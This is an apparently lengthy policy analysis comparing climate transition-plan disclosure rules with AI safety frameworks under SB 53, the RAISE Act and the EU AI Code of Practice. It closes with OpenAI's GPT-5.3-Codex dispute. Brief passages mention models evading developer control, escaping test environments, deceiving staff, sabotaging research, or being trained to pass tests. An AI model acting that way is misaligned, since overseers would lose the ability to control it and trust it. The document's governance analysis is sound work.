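The act defines catastrophic risk, so developers cannot choose which harms to write about, though they do choose the thresholds, tests and responses. Catastrophic risk broadly means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

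New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. New York's most important change to the contents is the deadline for reporting a safety incident, which is 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. A developer covered by both the New York and California laws will need a faster incident procedure in its framework.

### The contents of a framework under the Code

A provider that signs the Code commits itself to a more demanding list. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set it out under the first commitment of the Safety and Security chapter. Besides a high-level description of its existing and planned risk measures, the provider's framework must contain:

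- the trigger points at which it will run lighter tests during a model's life, such as an amount of training compute, and its reasons for choosing them
- its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including its risk tiers
- the safeguards it would need at each tier
- estimates of when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached
- whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead with a model, and by what process
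- who is responsible for assessing and reducing risks
- how it will update the framework

Risk tiers are the Code's version of capability thresholds. The provider must define them in terms of what a model can do, and they must be measurable. At least one must be a tier the model has not reached, so that a provider cannot publish only thresholds it has already dealt with. The Code requires tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, a provider can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

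SB 53 has no equivalent of the timeline estimates. The estimates can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the provider must justify them and state the underlying assumptions and uncertainties.

### The climate and AI lists side by side

The table matches the climate items with the nearest AI items. The climate column draws on IFRS S2 unless it names another source.

| Item | Climate rules | SB 53 | The Code |
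|---|---|---|---|
| Dated targets | Metric, starting point, period and milestones for each target | None | Forecast dates for exceeding the highest tier reached |
| Assumptions | Key assumptions behind the plan | None | Assumptions behind those forecasts |
| Dependencies | Whatever the plan relies on | None | None |
| Actions | Changes to operations, products and supply chain | Mitigations, and security for model weights | Safeguards needed at each tier |
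| Funding | Resources for the plan; capital deployed towards climate risks and opportunities; investment in the plan itself (ESRS E1) | None | Duty to allocate suitable money, staff and computing power, without figures |
| Progress | Performance against each target | Test results, in a separate report at each release | Test results, in a separate report on each model |
| Responsibility | Roles of board and management | Internal governance | Who is responsible for risk processes |
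| Executive pay | Share that depends on climate considerations | None | None |
| Outside checks | Whether a third party validated each target | Use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Outside influence on decisions; independent tests in the model report |
| Outside benchmarks | How the Paris Agreement informed each target | National, international and industry standards | At least the state of the art |
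| Major decisions | Whether the board considers climate risks in major transactions | Review before release or extensive internal use | Rule that the provider goes ahead only if risks are acceptable |
| Thresholds | None for the company's own conduct | Capability thresholds | Measurable risk tiers |
| Incidents | None | Identifying and responding to incidents | Tracking and reporting, under a separate commitment |

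On a first reading, the AI lists seem to lack dated targets, funding and stated assumptions, while the climate lists seem to lack capability thresholds and incident response.

The AI half of that claim is correct for SB 53. A developer could cover all ten topics without giving a date for any safeguard, a budget, or any assumption about how fast its models will improve. It could mention resources under the internal governance topic, but it does not have to.

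The claim is only partly right for the Code. Providers must state the assumptions behind each timeline estimate. The Code (Samwald et al.) also requires management to oversee a suitable allocation of people, money, information and computing power, but the provider's framework need not give amounts, so an outsider reading it could not tell whether the safety team had five people or five hundred. The Code does require dates, but these are forecasts of when a dangerous ability may arrive. Nothing in its list of contents requires the provider to commit to having a safeguard ready by a particular day.

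No item on the climate lists requires a company to say what it will do if its own plan goes wrong. A company that is counting on hydrogen, for instance, must list that dependency but need not have a fallback if the hydrogen doesn't arrive. Drafters of climate rules could borrow the conditional form from AI frameworks to fill this gap. Some climate plans do contain triggers, but these concern somebody else's behaviour. The Transition Plan Taskforce recommends that a company describe its escalation process or criteria for cases where its work with suppliers or customers does not lead to the changes it wants. It also mentions thresholds in lending policies. A bank might, for example, refuse loans to companies that earn more than a tenth of their revenue from coal. The June 2025 guidance from the IFRS Foundation leaves the escalation criteria out of its advice on engagement.

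Nothing in the climate lists resembles incident response. The closest item is the duty to report performance against each target and explain revisions, which addresses gradual failure. That makes sense for greenhouse gases, whose harm builds up over decades, but an AI developer may have to act within hours if someone steals its model weights or a model breaks into another company's systems.

The lack of targets on the AI side is harder to justify. A developer could set dates and budgets for building a filter, hiring security staff and contracting outside testers, which all take months, whether or not a model ever reaches the threshold. The usual argument for conditional commitments is that a developer can't schedule the arrival of a dangerous ability the way a steelmaker schedules a furnace, but this doesn't prevent it from scheduling its own work.

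### Describing an approach and reporting a value

SB 53 requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics, and this wording affects comparability more than the choice of topics does. On third parties, for example, one developer might write that two named organisations test every new model for three weeks before release, and another that it "engages external experts where appropriate". Both have described an approach. A reader can see that the first description is more specific, but can't measure the difference or tell whether the second developer's practice is worse.

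IFRS S2 requires each company to report its greenhouse gas emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale. Companies must generally measure them by the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a common accounting method. Investors can then rank steelmakers by emissions per tonne of steel and follow each one from year to year. They can also check a company's claims against its figures, and see, for example, whether its emissions are rising while it says it is "accelerating" its transition.

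Nobody has a comparable unit for AI risk. The Code lets a provider express its estimate of a risk as a score such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood against impact, or a probability distribution, which cannot be converted into one another. Even if two developers both report a number, they may have used different tests. A model that scores 30% on a hard test of hacking skill could be more dangerous than one that scores 70% on an easy test. A law that only required developers to publish a risk value would therefore produce figures that look comparable but are not, which may be worse than having no figures.

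Paragraph 33 of IFRS S2 suggests a middle course, because it specifies the details a company must disclose about a target but lets the company choose the target. An AI law could similarly require a developer to state, for each threshold, the name of the test, the score that triggers action, its best model's latest score and the date of that test. Developers' scores would still not be comparable with each other, but a reader could see how close each developer was to its own threshold and whether it had moved the threshold since last year. For items that a developer could not yet measure, the law could follow the Taskforce's rule on financial effects, under which a company gives the figure, or explains why it can't and describes the effect in words.

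Both AI regimes require assessment results, but in documents separate from the framework. Under SB 53, a large developer summarises its assessments and their results in a transparency report each time it releases a new frontier model, and states how far outside evaluators were involved. The Code requires a much fuller model report, which includes all relevant test results, how the provider ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Anyone who wants to know whether a model came near a threshold has to match the framework with the right report, and the Code's full reports go to the EU's AI Office. A climate report, by contrast, normally covers the target and the latest result together.

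### A safety promise rewritten as a transition plan

Suppose an AI developer makes this promise in its safety framework: "We will add safeguards before release if the model passes a cyber threshold." It does not identify the threshold or the safeguards, and nobody could check it until after a release, if then. With the items that IFRS S2 requires for a transition plan and its targets, the promise might look like this:

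> This commitment covers every model we release. Before release, we have each model attempt ten simulated attacks on a company network. In October 2026 our best model completed none of them. If a model completes two or more without human help, we will not release it until our misuse filter blocks at least 95% of harmful requests in a test by an outside security firm. The filter blocked 70% in October 2026. Our targets are 85% by March 2027 and 95% by June 2027, and we will publish the filter's result by the end of each of those months. Between July and December 2027, we expect to have a model that completes two attacks. This assumes that our training compute keeps growing at its present rate. We have set aside $15 million and 12 engineers for the filter. The work depends on the security firm having four weeks with each model. Our head of security is responsible for it and reports to the board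 every quarter. Each year we will publish the latest results and explain any missed date or changed target.

The scope, starting values, milestones, dates, outside check, yearly results and duty to explain changes come from the rules on targets. The assumption, the dependency and the resources come from paragraph 14, and the head of security and the board come from the governance rules. Publishing results in March and June goes further than the climate rules, which require only yearly reports. A yearly report in October 2027 might reveal a missed target after the developer needed the filter. The trigger, "if a model completes two or more", is the only part that was already in the original, and no climate list would have added it.

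Outsiders can learn that a developer is behind schedule before any model reaches the threshold. If the filter blocks only 78% of harmful requests in March 2027, the developer must publish that figure by the end of the month, three months before the earliest date on which it expects to need the filter. Under the original promise, outsiders would have had nothing to ask about. The forecast also lets them check whether the filter is due before it is needed, since a filter due in June 2027 would be of little use if the developer expected a dangerous model that January.

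Noisy measurement is a bigger problem for the rewritten version, which relies on tests of AI models, than for a carbon target. If a model has a one-in-five chance of completing each attack, independently of the others, it will complete fewer than two out of ten in about 38% of test rounds, and the developer would then release it without the filter. The Code requires providers to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for tests that understate what a model can do. The developer could run each attack many times, or lower the trigger to one completed attack, which would cut the chance of missing such a model to about 11%.

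Publishing this much detail could also help attackers or tempt the developer to train its model specifically to pass the tests, so some of it might have to stay out of the public version.

SB 53 does not require the second version. A developer could comply by naming its threshold and describing its safeguards in general terms. The Code would require the measurable threshold, the safeguards and the forecast with its assumptions, but not the $15 million, the 12 engineers or the dates by which the filter should work.

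## Whether the plan has to be good enough

An adequacy standard is an outside test of whether a plan's content is good enough, for example whether its targets are compatible with limiting warming to 1.5 °C. Without one, a regulator can check that a plan exists and covers the required topics, but cannot reject it for setting targets that are too low. None of the climate rules in the table lets a regulator reject a plan for that reason.

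| Instrument | Outside benchmark | Who judges the plan against it | What follows from a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFRS S2 and UK SRS S2 | None; the company says how the latest climate agreement informed its target | Investors, by whatever test they like | Nothing under the standard |
| ESRS E1 | 1.5 °C | The company explains, and readers judge | Readers can see it |
| EU due-diligence directive | None since Omnibus I | Nobody | Nothing |
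| SB 53 | A definition of catastrophic risk, but no limit on that risk | The developer | Nothing, unless the developer breaks its own framework |
| The Code | Risks must be "acceptable" under criteria the provider writes | The provider, then the EU's AI Office | The provider may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk |

### What the climate standards ask about ambition

IFRS S2 does not set a minimum level of ambition for emissions targets. A company must disclose how the latest international agreement on climate change, currently the Paris Agreement, informed each target. An oil company could comply by reporting that it had considered the agreement, concluded that its customers would not give up petrol quickly enough to meet the agreement's goals, and set a target consistent with 2.5 °C of warming.

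Companies that follow the Transition Plan Taskforce's voluntary framework also disclose whether their target aligns with any outside pathway they have taken into account. A pathway is a year-by-year course for emissions consistent with a given limit on warming. Three research centres at the London School of Economics point out in CETEx's *Submission to the UK Government consultation 'Climate-related transition plan requirements'* (2025) that the company chooses the pathway and that the framework has no rules on how to present the comparison. A company can therefore choose the pathway that makes its target look best.

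The benchmark in ESRS E1 is the goal of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. Under the 2023 text, a company with a plan must explain how its emissions targets are compatible with that goal. Çalık writes in *From Statute to Courtroom*, a post on the University of Oxford's law blog, that a similar duty survived Omnibus I, and companies still have to explain how their business fits the 1.5 °C goal.

Suppose a chemicals company plans to cut its emissions by 20% by 2030, while a credible 1.5 °C pathway for its sector requires 40%. An honest explanation would show a shortfall of 20 percentage points. Investors could ask about it at the annual meeting, and a bank might charge the company more for a loan, but the company could keep its 20% target. The weakness of this approach is that a company can hide the shortfall by describing its target as "informed by" climate science and leaving out the 40% figure.

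Çalık argues that a company that publishes a plan is in substance committing itself to it, because investors, lenders and courts will increasingly hold it to what it published. This may be true of ambitious plans, but a company that publishes a 20% target has committed itself only to 20%. The EU's due-diligence directive would have addressed weak targets by requiring companies to use best efforts to make their business compatible with 1.5 °C, but Omnibus I repealed that duty.

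### The case for and against a 1.5 °C requirement

In a 2025 consultation, the UK government asked whether the law should require transition plans to align with net zero by 2050, with interim targets in line with 1.5 °C pathways.

The environmental law organisation ClientEarth argued in its response that a rule that did not address ambition would be "simply not viable". Its most persuasive evidence on what companies do when they choose their own benchmarks was research by one of the LSE centres on more than 2,000 listed companies. The research found that those in high-emitting sectors were on course to exceed their 1.5 °C emissions budget, a limit on emissions per unit of output, by 61% between 2020 and 2050.

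ClientEarth also relied on the International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion that states must regulate the emissions of private companies in their jurisdiction. ClientEarth concluded that UK rules on corporate transition must align with the Paris temperature goal. But the opinion doesn't settle whether states must require transition plans, because a state can regulate private emissions in other ways, such as a carbon price or a ban on new coal plants. ClientEarth itself called a plan requirement "one way" for the UK to begin meeting its obligations.

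The International Regulatory Strategy Group (IRSG), which represents the UK financial industry, opposed any requirement to align with 1.5 °C. It argued that the pathway changes every year as the world uses up its remaining carbon budget, so a company could fall out of alignment without changing anything. It also argued that no single method of showing alignment has been widely adopted, and that a prescribed method could penalise companies that operate in emerging markets, as well as legitimate differences between sectors. IRSG preferred a commitment to net zero, which it considered simpler and more transparent.

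The moving-target argument is the weakest of these, because a regulator can keep the pathway fixed. CETEx accepts that average warming will almost certainly pass 1.5 °C within a decade, but argues that companies can still measure themselves against pathways that were aligned with 1.5 °C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. A company using such a pathway would have a stable test, though it could no longer claim that its plan was enough to keep the world below 1.5 °C.

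A net-zero date is simpler, but companies that meet the same date can emit very different amounts on the way. Suppose two companies each emit 10 million tonnes in 2025 and reach zero in 2050. If the first cuts its emissions by the same amount every year, it emits 125 million tonnes over the period, while the second emits 225 million if it holds its emissions constant until 2045 and then cuts them steadily to zero. A 2050 date is also wrong for some sectors. CETEx notes that many sectors do not have to reach net zero by 2050 for the world to stay on a 1.5 °C pathway, while electricity has to get there by 2035 in industrialised countries.

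IRSG's point about legitimate differences is much harder to answer, and CETEx largely concedes it. A sector benchmark describes the average company. Suppose the benchmark for steel in 2035 is one tonne of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and two steelmakers of equal size plan to reach 0.6 and 1.4. Together they meet the benchmark, and their total emissions are the same as if both had reached 1.0. If a law required every company to meet the benchmark, the second would break it, even if its ore and power supply made faster cuts far more expensive. Such a law could also weaken a carbon price, which works by letting companies with expensive cuts pay while others cut more.

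Courts have had the same difficulty. In 2021 a Dutch district court ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions, including those from the fuel it sells, by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024. According to ClientEarth, the court agreed that Shell has a duty to reduce its emissions, but felt unable to set a percentage for the emissions from its products and supply chain.

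CETEx therefore proposed introducing alignment in stages. The government would first name a benchmark for each sector, starting with sectors that already have credible pathways. A company whose target fell short of the benchmark would disclose and explain the "ambition gap", and one whose planned measures were not enough to meet its target would disclose an "implementation gap". Companies with foreign operations would compare those operations with global benchmarks, which partly addresses IRSG's concern about emerging markets. A duty to align could come later. ClientEarth wanted a duty from the start, but one that required only "best" or "reasonable" efforts and an explanation of any gap.

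IRSG was willing to accept a requirement that companies explain why they chose a pathway and how it differs from the UK's net-zero target. Both sides would therefore accept a published comparison with a national goal, but they disagree about who should choose the benchmark and whether missing it should ever be unlawful.

ClientEarth also put forward nine criteria for the benchmarks, written by a group of organisations that assess transition plans. A benchmark must, among other things, give at least a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, cover all the sector's material emissions, and not rely on carbon offsets. An independent body must produce it, with public review. A government that adopted these criteria could let companies choose among several pathways while ruling out easy ones.

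### SB 53 defines a catastrophe but sets no limit on the risk

California's SB 53 does contain an outside definition of the harm that matters. In the text reproduced by AGORA, catastrophic risk means "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities will lead to harm on a certain scale. An analysis of the bill published weeks before Newsom signed it, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), sets out the rest. The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model must "materially contribute" to death or serious injury for "more than 50 people", or to "more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

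- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or does something else on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes some risks, including those from information that is already public in a similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from falls in share prices.

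The definition sets how large the harm must be, but not how likely it must be before the developer has to hold back a model. Its only guide to probability is "foreseeable and material", which determines when a risk counts as catastrophic, not when it becomes unacceptable. The climate benchmark that ClientEarth recommends specifies both a temperature and a 50% chance of staying within it. SB 53 does not directly forbid a developer from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk, provided that the developer has followed its own framework and described the risks honestly.

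The developer makes the remaining choices. The act refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" and has the developer review the adequacy of its own mitigations when it decides whether to release a model. The committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. The act encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in what they disclose, but doesn't require it.

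Two developers with equally capable models could therefore owe very different precautions. One might set its biological threshold where a model could help a science graduate reproduce a known pathogen. The other might set its threshold where a model could design a new pathogen without expert help. If both models have reached the first threshold but not the second, only the first developer has to apply its stronger safeguards. The Attorney General might argue that the second threshold is too high to identify a catastrophic risk, as the act intends thresholds to do. But the act only requires a framework to describe the developer's approach, so this looks like a difficult case to win. New York and Illinois have followed California's pattern, and their laws probably leave developers much the same freedom.

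### How a provider decides under the Code

The Code goes further. Its fourth commitment requires a provider to judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable and to go ahead only if it is (Samwald et al.).

The provider first writes the criteria in its safety framework. For most risks, these criteria are the measurable risk tiers that the framework must contain. The provider must also describe how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the model's overall risk, and justify why this will keep the risk acceptable. SB 53 does not require this justification.

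The provider then tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and applies its criteria with a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that understate what the model can do, improvements in the model after the assessment, and safeguards that users get around.

Suppose a provider decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can complete 20% of a set of simulated cyberattacks. Its new model completes 14%, but its earlier models gained up to 8 percentage points after release, as users found better prompts and tools. If the provider adds a safety margin of 8 points, it has to assume the new model could reach 22%, so the model needs the stronger safeguards. If it adds 4 points, the total is 18% and the model doesn't need them. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure, so the provider would have to defend whichever margin it chose.

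If the risk is unacceptable, or the provider can foresee that it soon will be, the provider must act before proceeding. It may have to add safeguards, restrict access to the model, or withdraw a model already on sale. It then repeats the whole assessment.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) stresses that providers still decide how much risk is acceptable. In its view, the main protection is that a provider must set its criteria in advance, so it can't quietly relax them when a valuable model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. CSET noted that acceptable-risk thresholds seemed to be "almost universally undefined" in the industry at the time, so even a self-written threshold would be an advance.

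The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, does not approve the criteria beforehand. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires a provider to finalise its framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, and to give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. A provider that waits until both deadlines leaves the office about a week with the framework before release. By the time of release, the provider must also submit a report on the particular model that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins, and gives the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. These conditions are especially useful to a regulator, because the provider has to say in advance what evidence would prove it wrong.

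The AI Office's power to object comes from Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act; the Code gives it no veto. Under those articles, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce it. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that follows the Code can still face these requests because, under the Code's own text, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the act. The Commission could therefore consider a provider's criteria too lax even if the provider applied them faithfully.

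### AI has no equivalent of temperature

An obvious objection to borrowing adequacy standards from climate policy is that AI safety has no agreed outcome to measure, as climate policy does. Scientists can estimate how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit for a given chance of staying below 1.5 °C. Modellers divide that budget between sectors and years, and a company can compare its emissions with the result. The method works because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on global temperature whoever emits it.

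AI risk has no unit like the tonne of emissions, and test scores can't serve as one, because the danger from a model also depends on who can use it, what safeguards surround it, and how well potential targets can defend themselves. A regulator also can't calculate a total amount of tolerable AI risk from physical measurements and give each developer a share.

The objection is right that AI safety has no common unit, but it overstates what a common unit has achieved in climate policy. A temperature limit sets a goal for the world but not what each company must do to meet it. The Dutch appeal court stopped at that question, and CETEx and IRSG still disagree about it. So a common measure has not been enough to produce a binding adequacy standard for companies. Whether AI law can set such a standard without a common measure depends on what could replace the measure.

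Legislators could write the outcome into the law, as California has partly done with its thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. To turn that definition into a limit, they would have to add a probability, for example by requiring a developer to keep the chance of such an incident below one in a thousand per year. Compliance would be hard to check. A developer whose true risk was ten times the limit, at one in a hundred per year, would still have about a 90% chance of going ten years without an incident. A clean record would therefore be almost no evidence of compliance, and the regulator would have to rely on the developer's own estimates. A statutory harm level is still worth having because it stops developers from choosing definitions that exclude harms they would prefer not to discuss, but regulators can't check it against measured results as they can with an emissions figure.

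A process standard avoids the need to measure outcomes. Much of the Code works this way, requiring tests that are at least state of the art and safeguards that can withstand deliberate attack. An inspector can check whether a provider took these steps, but a provider can follow a careful process and still accept too much risk. Providers also help define what counts as good process. The Code's glossary defines best practice as what is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", so if all of them test poorly, poor testing could count as best practice. The requirement to use the state of the art offsets this to some extent, and CSET judged that the chapter went far beyond what companies were doing in 2025. The process standard probably raises the level of care for now, but it will keep doing so only if outside researchers keep improving the methods.

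Comparison with peers can work for narrow questions. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is already free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one. But comparison fails as a general test of adequacy whenever the whole group is doing badly. A company that matched its peers in the high-emitting sectors would be on course to overshoot its budget by about 61%, and analysts know this only because they have a budget to compare the group with. If every AI developer set its thresholds too high, a ranking would identify the least cautious developers without showing that the others were also unsafe.

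A regulator doesn't need a common unit to judge whether a provider's reasons are convincing. In the cyberattack example, the AI Office could ask why the provider chose a margin of 4 points when its own earlier models had gained 8. This kind of review is the most promising substitute, and the EU already has the legal means to carry it out. But it depends on officials who understand the tests and have time to read the reports, and they may treat similar providers differently. The review also starts late, because a provider can submit its justification on the day of release.

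California could get part of the benefit by adapting CETEx's ambition gap, without giving officials the power to reject a framework. A public body would publish reference thresholds, for example that a developer should add safeguards once its model can help a science graduate reproduce a known pathogen. A developer could set a higher threshold, but would have to disclose and explain that choice in its framework. The rule would make the difference visible, just as ESRS E1 can expose a 20% target where the pathway requires 40%, but it would not establish that the reference thresholds were safe.

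## Carrying out the plan and changing it

A law that binds a company to its own plan needs a rule about carrying out the plan and a rule about changing it. If the company only has to follow the plan, it can avoid a commitment by rewriting it, and if it only has to explain each change, it can leave the text alone and not follow it.

### Article 22 of the EU due-diligence directive

As adopted in 2024, Article 22 of the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive required companies with over 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover to adopt a transition plan and put it into effect. The plan had to aim, "through best efforts", to make the company's business compatible with limiting warming to 1.5 °C and with the EU's goal of climate neutrality by 2050. It had to contain:

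- targets for 2030 and for every fifth year up to 2050, with a basis in conclusive scientific evidence
- the main measures for reaching the targets, such as new technology or changes to what the company sells
- the investment and funding behind the plan, in figures
- the role of the company's board and management

Every 12 months the company had to update the plan and describe its progress towards the targets. A company that reported a plan under the EU's reporting rules counted as having adopted one, but still had to carry it out.

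The words "best efforts" meant that a company had to try to carry out its plan but did not have to succeed. A cement maker might have built its plan around a carbon-capture pipeline that the government then failed to build. If it had applied for a connection, set money aside and looked for alternatives, it would probably have met its duty despite missing the target. If it had done none of these things, it would probably have broken the law, even if a recession had cut its output enough for its emissions to fall on schedule.

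A company could change its plan in the yearly update, and the article did not forbid lowering a target. But every new version had to aim for compatibility with 1.5 °C, so a company could not keep lowering its targets until they were easy to meet.

Omnibus I deleted Article 22 before any company had to follow it. The official reasons were disproportionate burdens and legal uncertainty.

### Whether a weaker duty survives

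ClientEarth's *Sustainability Due Diligence after the Omnibus* (2026) argues that climate remains in the directive despite the deletion. Covered companies must still identify, prevent and address harm to people and the environment in their own operations and supply chains. An annex lists the harms that count, and one entry names "harmful emissions" separately from water and air pollution. ClientEarth concludes that the phrase must include greenhouse gases, because ordinary air pollution is already listed. Çalık makes the same argument more cautiously, calling this reading plausible.

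The argument is plausible, but a court could easily reject it. Legislators wrote a specific article on climate plans and then removed it, so a judge would have to accept that they abolished the duty there but kept part of it elsewhere. A claimant would also have to link one company's emissions to a particular harm, which is much harder than tracing a chemical spill to a factory.

Even if ClientEarth is right, the surviving duty is different from the one in Article 22. It would require a company to take appropriate measures against the harm its emissions cause, but it would not require dated targets or funding, or hold the company to a plan it had published. Omnibus I also lets companies check whether their due diligence is working every five years instead of every year, unless circumstances change significantly. ClientEarth's argument may help someone who wants to sue a large emitter, but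 it offers little to a legislator who wants companies to keep their own promises.

ClientEarth points out that the directive still lets member states set stricter climate rules in areas it does not fully harmonise, so a national parliament could probably restore a requirement for its own companies to have a transition plan.

### Reporting progress, and BP's retreat

IFRS S2 relies on disclosure alone. A company may abandon its plan, but because it must report its progress each year and explain revised targets, it can't do so silently if the change is material.

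BP, the British oil company, has cut back its transition plan twice. In August 2020 it announced that it would reduce its oil and gas production by 40% from 2019 levels by 2030. About 88% of shareholders who voted at its 2022 annual meeting backed its climate strategy. In February 2023, without holding another vote, BP reduced the planned cut to 25%. Two years later it dropped the 25% cut and set a 2030 target of 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels of oil equivalent a day, not far below the roughly 2.6 million it produced in 2019. It also lowered planned spending on low-carbon businesses by more than $5 billion a year.

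BP announced these changes openly and gave its reasons, so it would have had little trouble with IFRS S2. Article 22 as adopted would have been harder to satisfy, and it would have applied to BP because the company's EU sales were large enough. BP could have met the duty to put its plan into effect by weakening the plan at the yearly update and then carrying out the weaker version. But it would also have had to show that a plan to keep pumping nearly as much oil and gas as in 2019 was a best effort at compatibility with 1.5 °C. A duty to follow one's own plan prevents a retreat like BP's only if something, such as this outside benchmark, limits how far the company can weaken the plan.

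### The duty to comply in SB 53

California's SB 53 requires developers to "implement" and "comply with" a safety framework, and doesn't limit this duty to best efforts. But the act provides no benchmark and defines neither verb. On a natural reading, a developer implements its framework by putting in place the tests, staff and procedures it describes, and complies by using them whenever they apply.

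According to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review can end with no change. If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it has implemented or complied with the framework, unless it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

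The section doesn't specify what makes a modification material or what counts as an adequate justification, and the developer doesn't need anyone's approval for a modification. The developer has no duty to keep old versions online. The only record it must keep is the unredacted original of any document it publishes with redactions, which it must retain for five years.

The 30 days also start only once the developer has made the change. A developer could relax a safeguard on 1 June, release a model that needed the old safeguard on 2 June, and publish the new text with its reasons on 1 July. It is unclear whether the release would break the law. The Attorney General could argue that the published text binds the developer until it publishes another one. That seems the better reading, because otherwise nobody outside the company could know which rules applied. The legislature could settle this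 by adding that a change takes effect only on publication.

### The Code's rules on implementing and updating

The Code requires more of companies that sign it. According to Samwald and colleagues, a provider must put its framework into practice throughout a model's life. It runs the lighter tests it has scheduled, monitors the model after release and takes serious incidents into account. If the results warrant it, it widens the assessment or repeats the full one.

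A provider must also assess the framework itself every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that the provider is failing to follow it. Such grounds include a serious incident, a near miss, or a significant change in how the provider develops its models. An incident involving another company's similar model can also count. If a developer learned that a rival's model had escaped from a test environment, it would probably have to reassess its own framework straight away under the Code, but could wait for its next yearly review under SB 53.

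The assessment evaluates whether the framework suits the risks of the provider's models, now and over the next 12 months. It also records every instance since the last assessment in which the provider did not follow the framework, and why. If the provider risks departing from the framework again, it must write a plan to fix the problem. This is close to the progress reporting in IFRS S2. SB 53 has no similar requirement, since it prohibits developers from lying about their compliance but does not impose a general duty to list their failures.

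For every update, material or not, the provider must write a changelog that explains how and why it changed the framework, with a version number and a date. The five-day deadline for sending the framework to the AI Office applies to updates too. The new version must also be at least "state-of-the-art", so the Code's minimum standard changes as the state of the art advances. A provider that wanted to remove a safeguard its competitors all used would have to explain how the result still met that standard.

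| Instrument | Duty to carry out | Regular review | Rule on changes | Limit on weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 (deleted) | Put the plan into effect, through best efforts | Update every 12 months, with progress | None beyond the update | Compatibility with 1.5 °C |
| IFRS S2 | None | Yearly report on progress | Explain revised targets | None |
| SB 53 | Implement and comply | Yearly | Publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days | None |
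| The Code | Implement | Every 12 months or sooner, with a list of departures | Changelog with reasons for every update | State of the art |

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the act by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

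OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The framework's requirements for that level include safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These protect against a model that acts against its developer's wishes, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research, when the company uses it widely in its own work.

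That item does not mention autonomy, but according to the risk description in the neighbouring column, a model that can get around OpenAI's technical restrictions could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine the company's control of every other risk. Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

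OpenAI applied the condition in the risk column to the safeguards column as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and says it could suggest that every model rated High for cybersecurity needs the misalignment safeguards. According to the card, the intended meaning was that a model needs them only if it also has long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in proxy tests, that internal experts had confirmed the finding, and that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53.

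The plain reading favours the Midas Project. The safeguards column sets out what OpenAI will require, and the item on misalignment already contains one condition, that the internal deployment is large in scale. If OpenAI had wanted a second condition, it would have belonged there. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading has some basis, however. The only stated reason for the misalignment safeguards, in the risk column, depends on autonomy. The framework also has a separate entry on long-range autonomy, which requires a misalignment report if a model is rated High or Critical in any main category. This could apply to every such model, or only to those that also have long-range autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader's summary from April 2025, listed the misalignment safeguards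 among the requirements for a High cyber rating but added "probably". It was published ten months before the dispute began.

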